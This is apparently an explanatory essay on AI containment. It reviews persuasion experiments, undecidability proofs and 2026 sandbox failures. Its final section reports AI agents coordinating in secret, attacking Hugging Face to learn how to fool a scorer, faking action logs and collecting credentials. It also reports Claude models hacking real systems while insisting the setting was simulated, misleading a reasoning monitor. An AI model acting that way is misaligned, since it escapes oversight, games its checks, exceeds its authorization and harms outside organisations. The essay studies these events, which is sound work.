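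Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. If gatekeepers respond the same way, an AI would mainly persuade those who already lean towards releasing it. A laboratory could try to screen these people out before hiring, but screening would miss anyone who came to sympathise with the AI only after months in the job.

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave each participant a one-pound bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised more than 800,000 pounds for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence. The AI's lead was proportionally larger than in the political conversations, but the sums were small and few people oppose the cause.

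### Do the effects last?

Part of the change in opinion lasts for weeks. One month after the conversations with GPT-4o in the 2025 project, between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift remained. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 reduced people's belief in their favourite conspiracy theories by about 21 percent, and effects were still present after two months. Over longer periods, most of the change disappears. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

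The fading of persuasion over time would help keep an AI confined only if releasing it took a long time. A gatekeeper who can release the AI in one minute has to stay persuaded for only that minute. Even if the rules required a week's wait, much of the effect would probably remain, and the AI could keep repeating its case during that week.

People may also become harder to persuade with practice. At the start of the quiz, people followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the human persuaders' advice, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline was significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its later advice 60.5 percent of the time, down from 72.6 percent. Rejecting a human persuader's false argument in the same way made almost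 no difference.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that this protection depends on people learning the truth. Each participant discussed five reasoning questions with an AI assistant, and some of the assistants always argued for the wrong answer. People who saw the correct answer after each conversation came to follow these assistants 21 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people who never saw the answers. Without seeing the answers, people followed the assistants that were always wrong no less often than those that had always been right.

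The two results probably differ because the second set of questions was harder. People working alone got 70 percent of the first quiz right, so they could often see for themselves that Claude was wrong. In a trial run of the reasoning questions, people got only 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing. The keepers of a superintelligence would usually be unable to judge its answers for themselves, unless they had asked for something they could check, such as a formal proof.

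### An engineer and a chatbot

Researchers pay people to take part in experiments that last minutes. A few real cases show what can happen when people talk to an AI for much longer.

In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to find out whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. According to *Artificial Influence* (2023), an analysis of AI persuasion, he began to suspect while talking with the model that it was sentient, and then became convinced that it was. He published the conversations, and Google suspended and then dismissed him.

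Lemoine resembles a gatekeeper more closely than anyone in the experiments does. His job was to look for faults in the system, he understood the technology better than most people, and he broke his employer's rules on the system's behalf. As far as anyone knows, nobody had instructed LaMDA to win him over. He didn't release the model, though, and the case became famous partly because his colleagues hadn't reacted the same way. But one such reaction would be enough in a laboratory where any single employee could release the system.

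Users' attachment to an AI system can also put pressure on the company that runs it. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and users protested so strongly that it restored the older model for paying customers within days. Some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite renewed protests. The model had not organised the users, who wanted a familiar product back. But they got a company to temporarily reverse a decision about an AI system, and a boxed AI with millions of admirers would have allies its gatekeepers did not know.

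People can respond this way even to a simple machine. *It was Tragic* (2025), a study of how people react when a robot shuts down, summarises earlier experiments in which robots objected to being switched off. When a robot protested emotionally, people tended to see it as more human and leave it on. People who already liked robots were more likely to do as the robot asked. Participants lost nothing by leaving a small robot on, though, so these experiments show only that a plea can work on people who have little reason to refuse.

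### Nobody has tested an AI in the box

No sound experiment has yet had an AI system play the prisoner against a human gatekeeper. Hobbyists have asked language models to play the part, but these scenes were labelled as simulations, had no comparison group and had nothing at stake, so they show little more than that a model can write such a scene.

A proper test would be feasible. Researchers could hire gatekeepers, explain exactly what the AI will try to do and pay them well for keeping it in. They could then randomly assign each gatekeeper to an AI system or a skilled human player, without saying which, and publish every result. If human players got out in 10 percent of games and the AI in 20 percent, about 200 games with each would usually be enough to detect the difference. The contest with debaters involved thousands of conversations, so this study would not be large by current standards.

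The main trials also leave open whether a model would try to get out when nobody has asked it to, because the researchers gave the AI its goal in all of them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four leading models from 2025 agreed to argue the assigned side in every conversation. To try to get out unasked, a boxed AI would need an aim of its own, or one that somebody had given it by mistake.

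### Thirteen points and a locked door

Moving someone from 40 to 53 on a scale of agreement is a much smaller feat than getting a gatekeeper to disobey orders. Participants in the political experiments had no duty to resist, lost nothing by changing their minds and mostly didn't see the conversation as a contest. A gatekeeper would have instructions, colleagues and a good idea of the AI's goal.

Knowing that they are talking to an AI may not, by itself, help people much to resist persuasion. In the debates with GPT-4, participants recognised the AI about three times out of four, and those who thought they were facing an AI moved further towards its position than those who thought they were facing a human. Knowing the AI's motive should help more, but none of these trials measured how much.

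A shift in average opinion can also have a large effect on rare behaviour. Suppose a laboratory scored its guards' willingness to open the box from 0 to 100, and any guard above 50 would open it. If the scores followed a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 10, about one guard in 740 would open the box before any conversation. If the AI raised every score by 13 points, about one in 22 would, and if it raised them by 30 points, half would. These numbers are invented, and real guards may not act on their opinions so simply, but a moderately persuasive AI could be a serious problem for a laboratory with many guards and only a minor one for a laboratory with a few very reluctant guards.

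Extending the measurements to a superintelligence is much more speculative. If size were all that mattered, adding ten points to the average shift would take about two million times as much computing power. A sceptic could reasonably conclude that persuasion is reaching a limit, and Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication that predict such a limit. But the trend describes one family of systems, most of which persuade by supplying many facts quickly. A superintelligence might find a better approach, and final training already matters more than size.

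By 2026, AI systems that were still far from superintelligent had beaten the best human persuaders, at least in text, so the experiments show that it is possible to be more persuasive than the best humans. How much more is unknown, because every system that researchers have tested is close to the human range. Some guards may break an order under persuasion only slightly stronger than what produces a 13-point shift, while others may never break one, however strong the persuasion.

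## Is there a mathematical proof that a superintelligence cannot be contained?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) proves that no computer program can tell, for every program and every input, whether running that program on that input would harm people. The paper is often credited with proving that containment is impossible, but its result is narrower than that. A proof that containment is impossible would settle whether a gatekeeper could hold out against a superintelligence, which otherwise depends on facts about people that nobody can measure yet. The paper drew a lot of press coverage when a journal published it, but Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) had already posted the same proof as a preprint under the same title.

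### The halting problem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. One that counts down from ten and quits will halt, and one that prints "hello" over and over never will. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. A program could test the zeros of the zeta function one after another and stop if it found a counterexample to the Riemann hypothesis. Until Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis in November 2026, nobody could be sure that this program would run forever. Watching it run could not have shown this, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day.

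The halting problem is to find a single method that correctly determines, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists, which means the problem is undecidable. The logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent result.

To see why, suppose somebody has written a program, Halt(*T*, *I*), that always reports correctly whether program *T* stops on input *I*. Programs are just text, so one program can be the input to another, or even to itself. Somebody could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program *T* and works like this:

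1. It uses Halt to find out whether *T* stops when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary stops at once.

When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if Halt reports that it will stop, and stops if Halt reports that it will loop forever. Halt is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares Halt to a library catalogue that lists, for every book, whether its author will write a sequel. If one author looks up her own book and does the opposite, the catalogue will be wrong about her, but it could still be right about every other book. Similarly, Turing's result doesn't stop people from working out that a particular program will stop.

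### From stopping to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect detector of harm would also solve the halting problem, even if people have defined harm precisely and can wait as long as necessary for the answer.

1. Suppose that a program, Harm(*R*, *D*), always reports correctly whether running program *R* on data *D* would harm people.
2. Choose any program *T* and any input *I*. Running *T* in a sealed computer harms nobody, whatever it calculates.
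3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in this harmless way and then does something certain to hurt people, such as opening a dam above a town.
4. If *T* stops, HaltHarm goes on to open the dam. If *T* runs forever, HaltHarm never gets that far. It therefore harms people exactly when *T* stops on *I*.
5. Use Harm to check HaltHarm. "Yes" means that *T* stops, and "no" means that it runs forever.

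Harm would therefore solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*, which is impossible, so Harm cannot exist. The argument does not require anyone to run HaltHarm.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this theorem to containment by defining a superintelligence as containable if some strategy stops it from acting whenever its program would harm people, and lets it act otherwise. Such a strategy would need the impossible program Harm, so they conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem. But a machine in a vault with its power off isn't contained in this sense, even though it will never hurt anyone, because its keepers are also preventing harmless actions. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out preventing harm by blocking some harmless actions as well.

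### Prediction, walls and persuasion

The theorem concerns whether harm can be predicted, not whether a machine could break out of its box or talk a gatekeeper into opening it. The proof relies on a working box, since *T* must be harmless while it runs in isolation. In the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues start with a superintelligence that people have already confined perfectly and ask whether experts could verify that it was safe to release. Chalmers's view that a leakproof box is impossible or pointless is a separate argument about what people would do.

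When a gatekeeper in an AI-box game gives in, that is evidence of human weakness, not evidence that containment is undecidable. Undecidability means that no program can correctly answer a mathematical question for every input. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, nevertheless cites the releases in Yudkowsky's and Corwin's games as reasons to expect that containment is undecidable.

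Fox's main criticism, about the use of Rice's theorem, is better. The theorem extends Turing's result to every question about what a program computes, provided that the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Alfonseca and colleagues use it to argue that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Fox replies that intelligence may depend on how a program works as well as on its answers. ChatGPT, for example, would have seemed less intelligent if it had taken a year to reply to each question. Containment may also depend on the process, because a program could write a secret in its memory, where anyone watching could read it, and then erase it before giving a harmless answer. Rice's theorem doesn't cover such cases. However, the proof using HaltHarm doesn't need Rice's theorem, and Fox accepts that the result about harm holds under Alfonseca and colleagues'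 own definition.

### A cautious checker

Even without a perfect checker, people can use one that rejects any program it cannot confirm is safe. Suppose a laboratory has a computer that can open a dangerous valve. Before a program runs on that computer, the checker runs it on the same data in a sealed copy of the system for at most 1,000 steps. The checker approves the program if it stops within that limit without sending a command to open the valve, and rejects it otherwise.

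| Program | What it would do | Limit of 1,000 steps | Limit of 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up a list | Stops safely after 200 steps | Approved | Approved |
| Plans a delivery route | Stops safely after 6,000 steps | Refused | Approved |
| Runs a clock | Runs safely forever | Refused | Refused |
| Opens the valve | Does harm at step 50 | Refused | Refused |
| Waits, then opens the valve | Does harm at step 2 million | Refused | Refused |

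This checker never approves a harmful program, including the one that waits. At the lower limit, it also rejects two of the three safe programs. Raising the limit lets it approve the delivery planner, but it will reject the clock at any limit. The clock would pass if the laboratory added a second rule approving any program that has no means of operating the valve. But the theorem implies that however many rules the laboratory adds, a checker that never approves a harmful program will always fail to approve some safe ones.

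Alfonseca and colleagues concede in the journal version, though not in the preprint, that approximate methods could leave an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". Refusing a safe program counts as an error too, and the checker in the example makes only this kind, so a positive error rate doesn't mean that some disaster must eventually get through.

The loss could be large in practice, because the most useful programs may be among the hardest to clear. An AI that manages a hospital has no natural stopping point and must respond to events that nobody foresaw. The valve example also makes harm easy to recognise, since a sensor can detect whether the valve is open. A sealed test would help much less with a drug design that caused birth defects years later.

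### Does a superintelligence have to run every program?

Engineers seldom need a method that works for all programs, because they only have to check the one they are building. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, compares this with mathematics, where people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every statement. Similarly, anyone can predict what a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes will do, and engineers have formally proved that a whole operating system works as they intended.

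Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They argue that formal verification works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change could not be so restricted. They therefore assume that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. If it ran whatever program it found in its data, and did something harmful once that program finished, no checker could correctly predict for every possible set of data whether the machine would do harm. So the theorem can apply to a single machine as well as to programs in general.

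CSER answers that designers could build the machine so that it doesn't run arbitrary programs. A machine isn't unpredictable just because it can run them. Turing observed that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber could carry out any program too, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do. An ordinary office computer could also run any program if it had enough memory. The proof doesn't depend on intelligence, so it applies to phone apps as much as to superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues admit that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. That doubt is reasonable, but it rests on what a very clever machine might do, not on the theorem.

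Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with an example that now supports both sides. Among simple programs of a given size, the "busy beaver" is the one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before it stops. In 1989 two researchers found the best candidate with five internal states, which runs for 47,176,870 steps. Alfonseca and colleagues argued that a superintelligence would be harder to check than these tiny programs, about 40 of which were still unresolved when they wrote. In 2024 an online collaboration produced a computer-checked proof that the 1989 candidate is the five-state busy beaver. The work took 35 years for programs small enough to write on a postcard, but people settled every case they needed without a general method.

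CSER grants that complex AI systems may be unpredictable in practice, and considers this a serious source of risk. Formal verification also requires an exact definition of what a program must never do. Engineers can write one for an operating system, but nobody has written one for "never harm people". Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a definition exists, so their theorem does not address what may be the hardest part of verification.

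### Machines built to stop

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can check every AI, and conclude that developers should build AI systems to be checkable from the start. Developers would begin with a few components they had proved safe and combine them only in ways that keep the result safe. Every system would also have to stop after a limited number of steps, which a simple counter can enforce. A checker could then test a program like HaltHarm by running it until the counter runs out and seeing what it does.

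Checking one input is then straightforward, but checking them all usually takes too long. An input *L* bits long has 2^*L* possible values. For 100 bits, or about twelve characters of text, a computer testing a trillion inputs a second would need 40 billion years. Melo and colleagues therefore propose a filter. A second program checks each answer before it leaves the system, and the filter replaces any answer that fails with a dummy answer already known to be acceptable. If the checking program is correct, every answer that gets out is acceptable, although some will be less useful than the original.

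An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly, so even if each reply ends on time, the agent could go on requesting new ones forever. The number of calls therefore needs its own limit. The inputs must be limited too. Suppose a program receives a number *n*, runs another program *T* for *n* steps, and does harm if *T* has finished by then. The first program always stops, but finding out whether any *n* would lead to harm means solving the halting problem for *T*. Melo and colleagues avoid this by fixing the length of the input.

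This is a good answer to the theorem, but it does not solve the larger problem of containment. A machine can write a letter that persuades its gatekeeper to open the box and still stop on schedule. The filter would catch the letter only if the judge recognised the danger, and Melo and colleagues say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. They claim only that a guarantee of stopping makes it possible to decide whether a system is safe, not that it makes the system safe.

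The halting problem strictly concerns machines with unlimited memory. Every real computer has a limited number of possible states, so a big enough checker could in principle go through them all without contradicting the theorem. But nobody could ever carry out this check, because even a million bits of memory has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

### Machines that rewrite themselves

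Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies to Melo and colleagues. He grants that a checker can in principle determine whether any one fixed, finite system is aligned, but says this may take impossibly long, as a complete analysis of chess would. He also proves that no single method can do this for every finite system. An AI that keeps modifying itself might become any of these systems, so a certificate for its current version might not apply to later ones.

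He argues that no checker can do all three of these things: never approve an unsafe system, approve every safe one, and finish in a reasonable time. The valve checker may reject some safe systems so that it can do the other two. That seems a sensible choice for a laboratory that has time to wait, but a harder one for a company whose rivals are under pressure to move quickly.

A system can keep changing what it does and still have a permanent guarantee of safety, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes otherwise. For example, a program could print the number 1 and, at each update, rewrite itself to print the next whole number. It would never stop changing, but a one-line proof shows that it would never print a negative number. His theorem rules out a general method for predicting the effects of self-modification, but developers could still allow only changes they can prove safe. An AI restricted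 in this way might improve much more slowly.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go further and conclude from undecidability that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI. This doesn't follow, because a program that nobody can verify may still be safe. They suggest using a variety of AI agents to keep any one of them from becoming dominant, and they tested the idea in ten ethical debates among chatbots. Openly available models changed their positions more often than commercial ones when contrarian agents pressed them. This is far from showing that a diverse group of chatbots could restrain a superintelligence.

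### Yampolskiy's claim that AI is uncontrollable

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a much broader claim in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI by any means, whether or not it is in a box, and that they can make it safer but never completely safe. He accepts that people can fully verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses, but his argument is about a superintelligence that improves itself.

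He distinguishes four kinds of control by imagining a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because exercise would benefit them.

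Yampolskiy argues that none of these gives people both complete safety and complete control. Explicit control fails because a machine can obey the order "Disobey!" only by disobeying. Under delegated control, the machine makes the decisions, so people have no control. The other two trade some safety for some control, or the reverse.

The paradox proves very little. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) describe uncontrollability as proven only "under degenerate conditions" and point out that the same proof would apply to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to a person's control over themselves. A soldier can't obey the order "Disobey!" either, but armies still control their soldiers most of the time. Brcic and Yampolskiy leave the status of the other three kinds of control open.

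Yampolskiy also raises the burden of proof, complaining that researchers work on controlling AI although nobody has shown that the problem can be solved. But he also quotes a reply by Yudkowsky, who is himself pessimistic, that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every mind anyone could ever design, and a single counterexample would refute it. Nobody has proved that the kind of control people actually want is possible or that it is impossible, so the lack of a proof is a poor reason to favour either side.

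Yampolskiy's most serious argument is that when a failure could end humanity, "there is no such thing as partial safety". Taken literally, this is wrong. A machine with a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe each year would almost certainly cause one within a century, while a machine with a one in a million chance each year would have about a one in ten thousand chance of doing so. Yampolskiy himself allows that trading some capability for some control could produce a very beneficial system with only limited risk. But small risks add up across many machines. If a million machines each had an independent one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 percent.

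## Are today's AI systems kept in boxes, and have the boxes held?

Developers of the leading AI systems use boxes mainly while they train and test a model. Once they release it, they usually connect it to the internet. In 2026 several of the boxes used for training and testing failed, and in the most serious case hundreds of AI agents broke into another company's computers.

### From a text window to the run of a computer

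When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it resembled the classic box in that it could exchange text with users but could not look at the web. Unlike a box with one cautious gatekeeper, it was open to anyone who made an account, and by one estimate it had 100 million users within about two months.

The restriction to text did not last. In February 2023 Microsoft connected an OpenAI model to its search engine, Bing, and the following month OpenAI began letting ChatGPT browse the web for some users. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. More than a billion people now use AI, and AI agents write and run programs and work for hours on computers that may hold their users' files and passwords.

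Developers connected their models to the internet, without any AI having to persuade them, because a chatbot that can look up today's train times is more useful than one that can't. Every box trades usefulness for safety. In 1993 Vinge forecast that people would favour less restricted machines. He had built-in rules in mind, but the forecast fits internet access at least as well, since a company that kept its chatbot offline would have lost customers to its rivals. Competition probably wasn't the only cause, because developers would have wanted useful products anyway and the models of 2023 were too weak to do much harm online.

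Today the AI box is mostly a sandbox, a restricted computing environment for running or testing software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers that carry out a model's actions, and says the company disables internet access for some tasks. A sandbox normally has no gatekeeper for the model to talk to. The barrier is software, so a flaw in it can let the model out even if the staff would never agree to release it.

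### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block hacking to see everything the models could do. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another.

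About 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two people at METR and one at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI says the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers.

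The agents were trying to pass the test. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible, because the flaw the agent had to use did not lead to the hidden data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one they had solved.

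By the time of the attack, the agents knew how to get the answers by cheating. But they believed an automatic scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for it, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

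Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One called it "arguably unauthorized" and possibly risky, then added "Yet goal solution." Over 90 percent of the 533 agents on the message board at the time joined in. Wijk and colleagues attribute this to the agents' belief that the research would help everyone on the board and their general inclination to help peers. OpenAI had trained models to cooperate on shared tasks, and it thinks the habit carried over to agents that were supposed to work alone.

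People were slow to understand what was happening. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using such a message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a security incident in early July did not realise how significant this was. Their repairs accidentally erased the messages. The tests restarted on 7 July, and within about a day agents had set up a new board. Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, but investigators could not establish why. Hugging Face locked out the others the next day. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and its staff linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they shut the agents down only after the attack on another company.

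An unusual weakness of the investigation is that it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they used the model to analyse it. They did not catch it lying but were not confident that they would have. The main findings about scale are probably reliable because they rest on tens of thousands of stored messages, but the account of why the agents acted is less certain.

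### Anthropic's four cases

Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Anthropic had found three cases in which a Claude model broke into real organisations' systems during a hacking exercise, and it found a fourth in August. In all four, Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up, built by an outside partner, left the connection open.

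| Model | How it regarded its target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Said repeatedly that everything was simulated, despite strong evidence to the contrary | Published a malicious program that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company, but assumed it was the intended target because the names matched | Downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records |
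| Internal research model | Tested the internet and concluded that it was a complete replica | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Not yet analysed in depth | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task |

Anthropic discovered all of this by searching old records, in one case about seven months after the event. It found nothing else as serious in a wider search of 481 million records. That is reassuring about how often such events had happened, but much less reassuring about what a model does given the opportunity, because few of those records can have involved both a hacking task and an open connection.

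In July Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures than to bad behaviour by the models, since Claude kept saying that it was in a simulation. Anthropic changed its mind in September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from several points in the incident, editing what it saw to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue. Even the research model may have stopped only by luck, because it continued the attack in most of the re-runs.

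### Two and a half hours in September

The next failure at OpenAI came on 20 September, when a model in training was working on a research question rather than a hacking test. The model was using a stored copy of the web in place of the live one, but it found a gap in the restrictions and sent questions to a chatbot on the public internet. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", OpenAI wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026).

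This time the monitoring worked. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the model's first successful question, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but the mechanism failed, and nobody shut the run down manually until roughly two and a half hours after the alarm. OpenAI then paused all training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools, and abandoned the training of the model involved.

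The model did little outside harm because it had only asked another AI for help. Other disclosures that month were more embarrassing. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that in June an agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site. OpenAI did not tell the authorities until September, and it said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records.

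### Reckless models or careless tests?

Some people regard the Hugging Face attack as the predictable result of a badly designed test. "It was asked to do something, and it did it", one of them told Scientific American, adding that the agent had "not gone rogue". A good deal of evidence supports this view. OpenAI and Anthropic had told their models to hack, with the usual safeguards off. Many of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, and Anthropic's models had false information about where they were. Anthropic believes its four cases would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

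OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can now get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. One of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it "might be the last one we get".

The sceptics are right that the agents were pursuing the task and not a secret ambition. But nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions told them to use only the specified flaw. OpenAI also looked back at a training run that contributed to the main model and found that the training had rewarded elaborate cheating, which became more common as the run went on. Impossible tasks gave the model a reason to cheat in July, but it had learned to cheat before then. The September case also makes it hard to blame everything on hacking tests.

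Anthropic tried to measure the tendency directly with a simulated exercise that could be solved only by leaving the permitted area. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of attempts. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. The newer models always said first, correctly, that the situation was simulated, so the figure could overstate how often they would harm a real company. It could also understate this if a model calls a situation simulated whenever that lets it continue, as Mythos 5 had.

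If a box fails because someone set it up carelessly, that is little comfort to anyone who relies on boxes, because people will go on making mistakes and a box is supposed to hold when the system inside it behaves badly. Small mistakes are more dangerous when there are many agents. Suppose each agent has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a particular hole in the box. With 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one finds it is 86 percent, and if the agents can exchange messages, the others soon learn about it.

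### No gatekeeper gave in

OpenAI's agents got past software, and Anthropic's models found the connection already open. None of these systems got out by persuading a person to release it, as the AI tries to do in an AI-box game, so the incidents are no evidence of how well an AI could persuade a gatekeeper.

Some exchanges between machines were closer to the AI-box game. Agents on the message board recruited others for experiments likely to ruin the recruits' own chances of passing, and sometimes pressured them heavily. When one agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's system because doing so would be unauthorised, another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

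An AI can also mislead an AI that is watching it. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. One type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too. Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to avoid oversight, and a different kind of monitor, which blocks actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour. Still, the result is a warning to developers who want simpler AI systems to guard more capable ones.

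The investigators also found no system that sought freedom for its own sake. In Anthropic's cases the models never pursued anything beyond the exercise, and OpenAI's agents were trying to get a passing score. The case for expecting a takeover doesn't depend on AI wanting freedom, though, because access and resources are instrumental goals, meaning they help with almost any task. In July, some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and, without being programmed to, collected passwords and access that might be useful to the group, which they called a "swarm". This is some of the best evidence so far that instrumental goals can appear in real systems, although these agents sought resources only for a test that would be over in days.

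Agents also tampered with the records of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 records contained faked entries, all of them small trials. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. But the faked entries could also have deceived a person relying on those records.

People could still stop these systems once they noticed what was happening. Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out, and OpenAI's staff ended the September run by hand. Both responses came late, and Anthropic's staff noticed nothing until long after the tests had ended. Boxes that fail to contain today's models would not hold a superintelligence, and a better box that does contain them might not hold one either.

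### Thirty-five seconds

OpenAI responded to the July attack by pausing some training for two weeks in August, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. After the September case, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of a major training run before continuing it. In October, Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that OpenAI's most advanced models would no longer have internet access during training.

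OpenAI set out its new rules on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), models train without live internet access, and a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If that system fails, the models also stop.

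With these arrangements, the September model would have been online for less than 16 minutes instead of about two hours and 42 minutes, even if staff had again taken three minutes to respond. The arrangements would have helped much less in July, when OpenAI took more than a week to discover the attack, because the 35 seconds begin only when somebody or something decides to intervene. For Vinge's prisoner, who thinks a million times faster than the people outside, 35 seconds would be about 13 months. The rules also do not change the larger pattern, since OpenAI boxes its unreleased models most tightly.

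Anthropic tightened its monitoring and set requirements for the outside partners that test its unreleased models. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

Vinge's forecast suggests that a company can't hold back for long on its own. Fortune (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look more careful while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help create a way to slow development if necessary. An agreement among the companies themselves might be illegal, and TechSpot reports that their leaders' public support for slowing down has already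 helped prompt an antitrust lawsuit.

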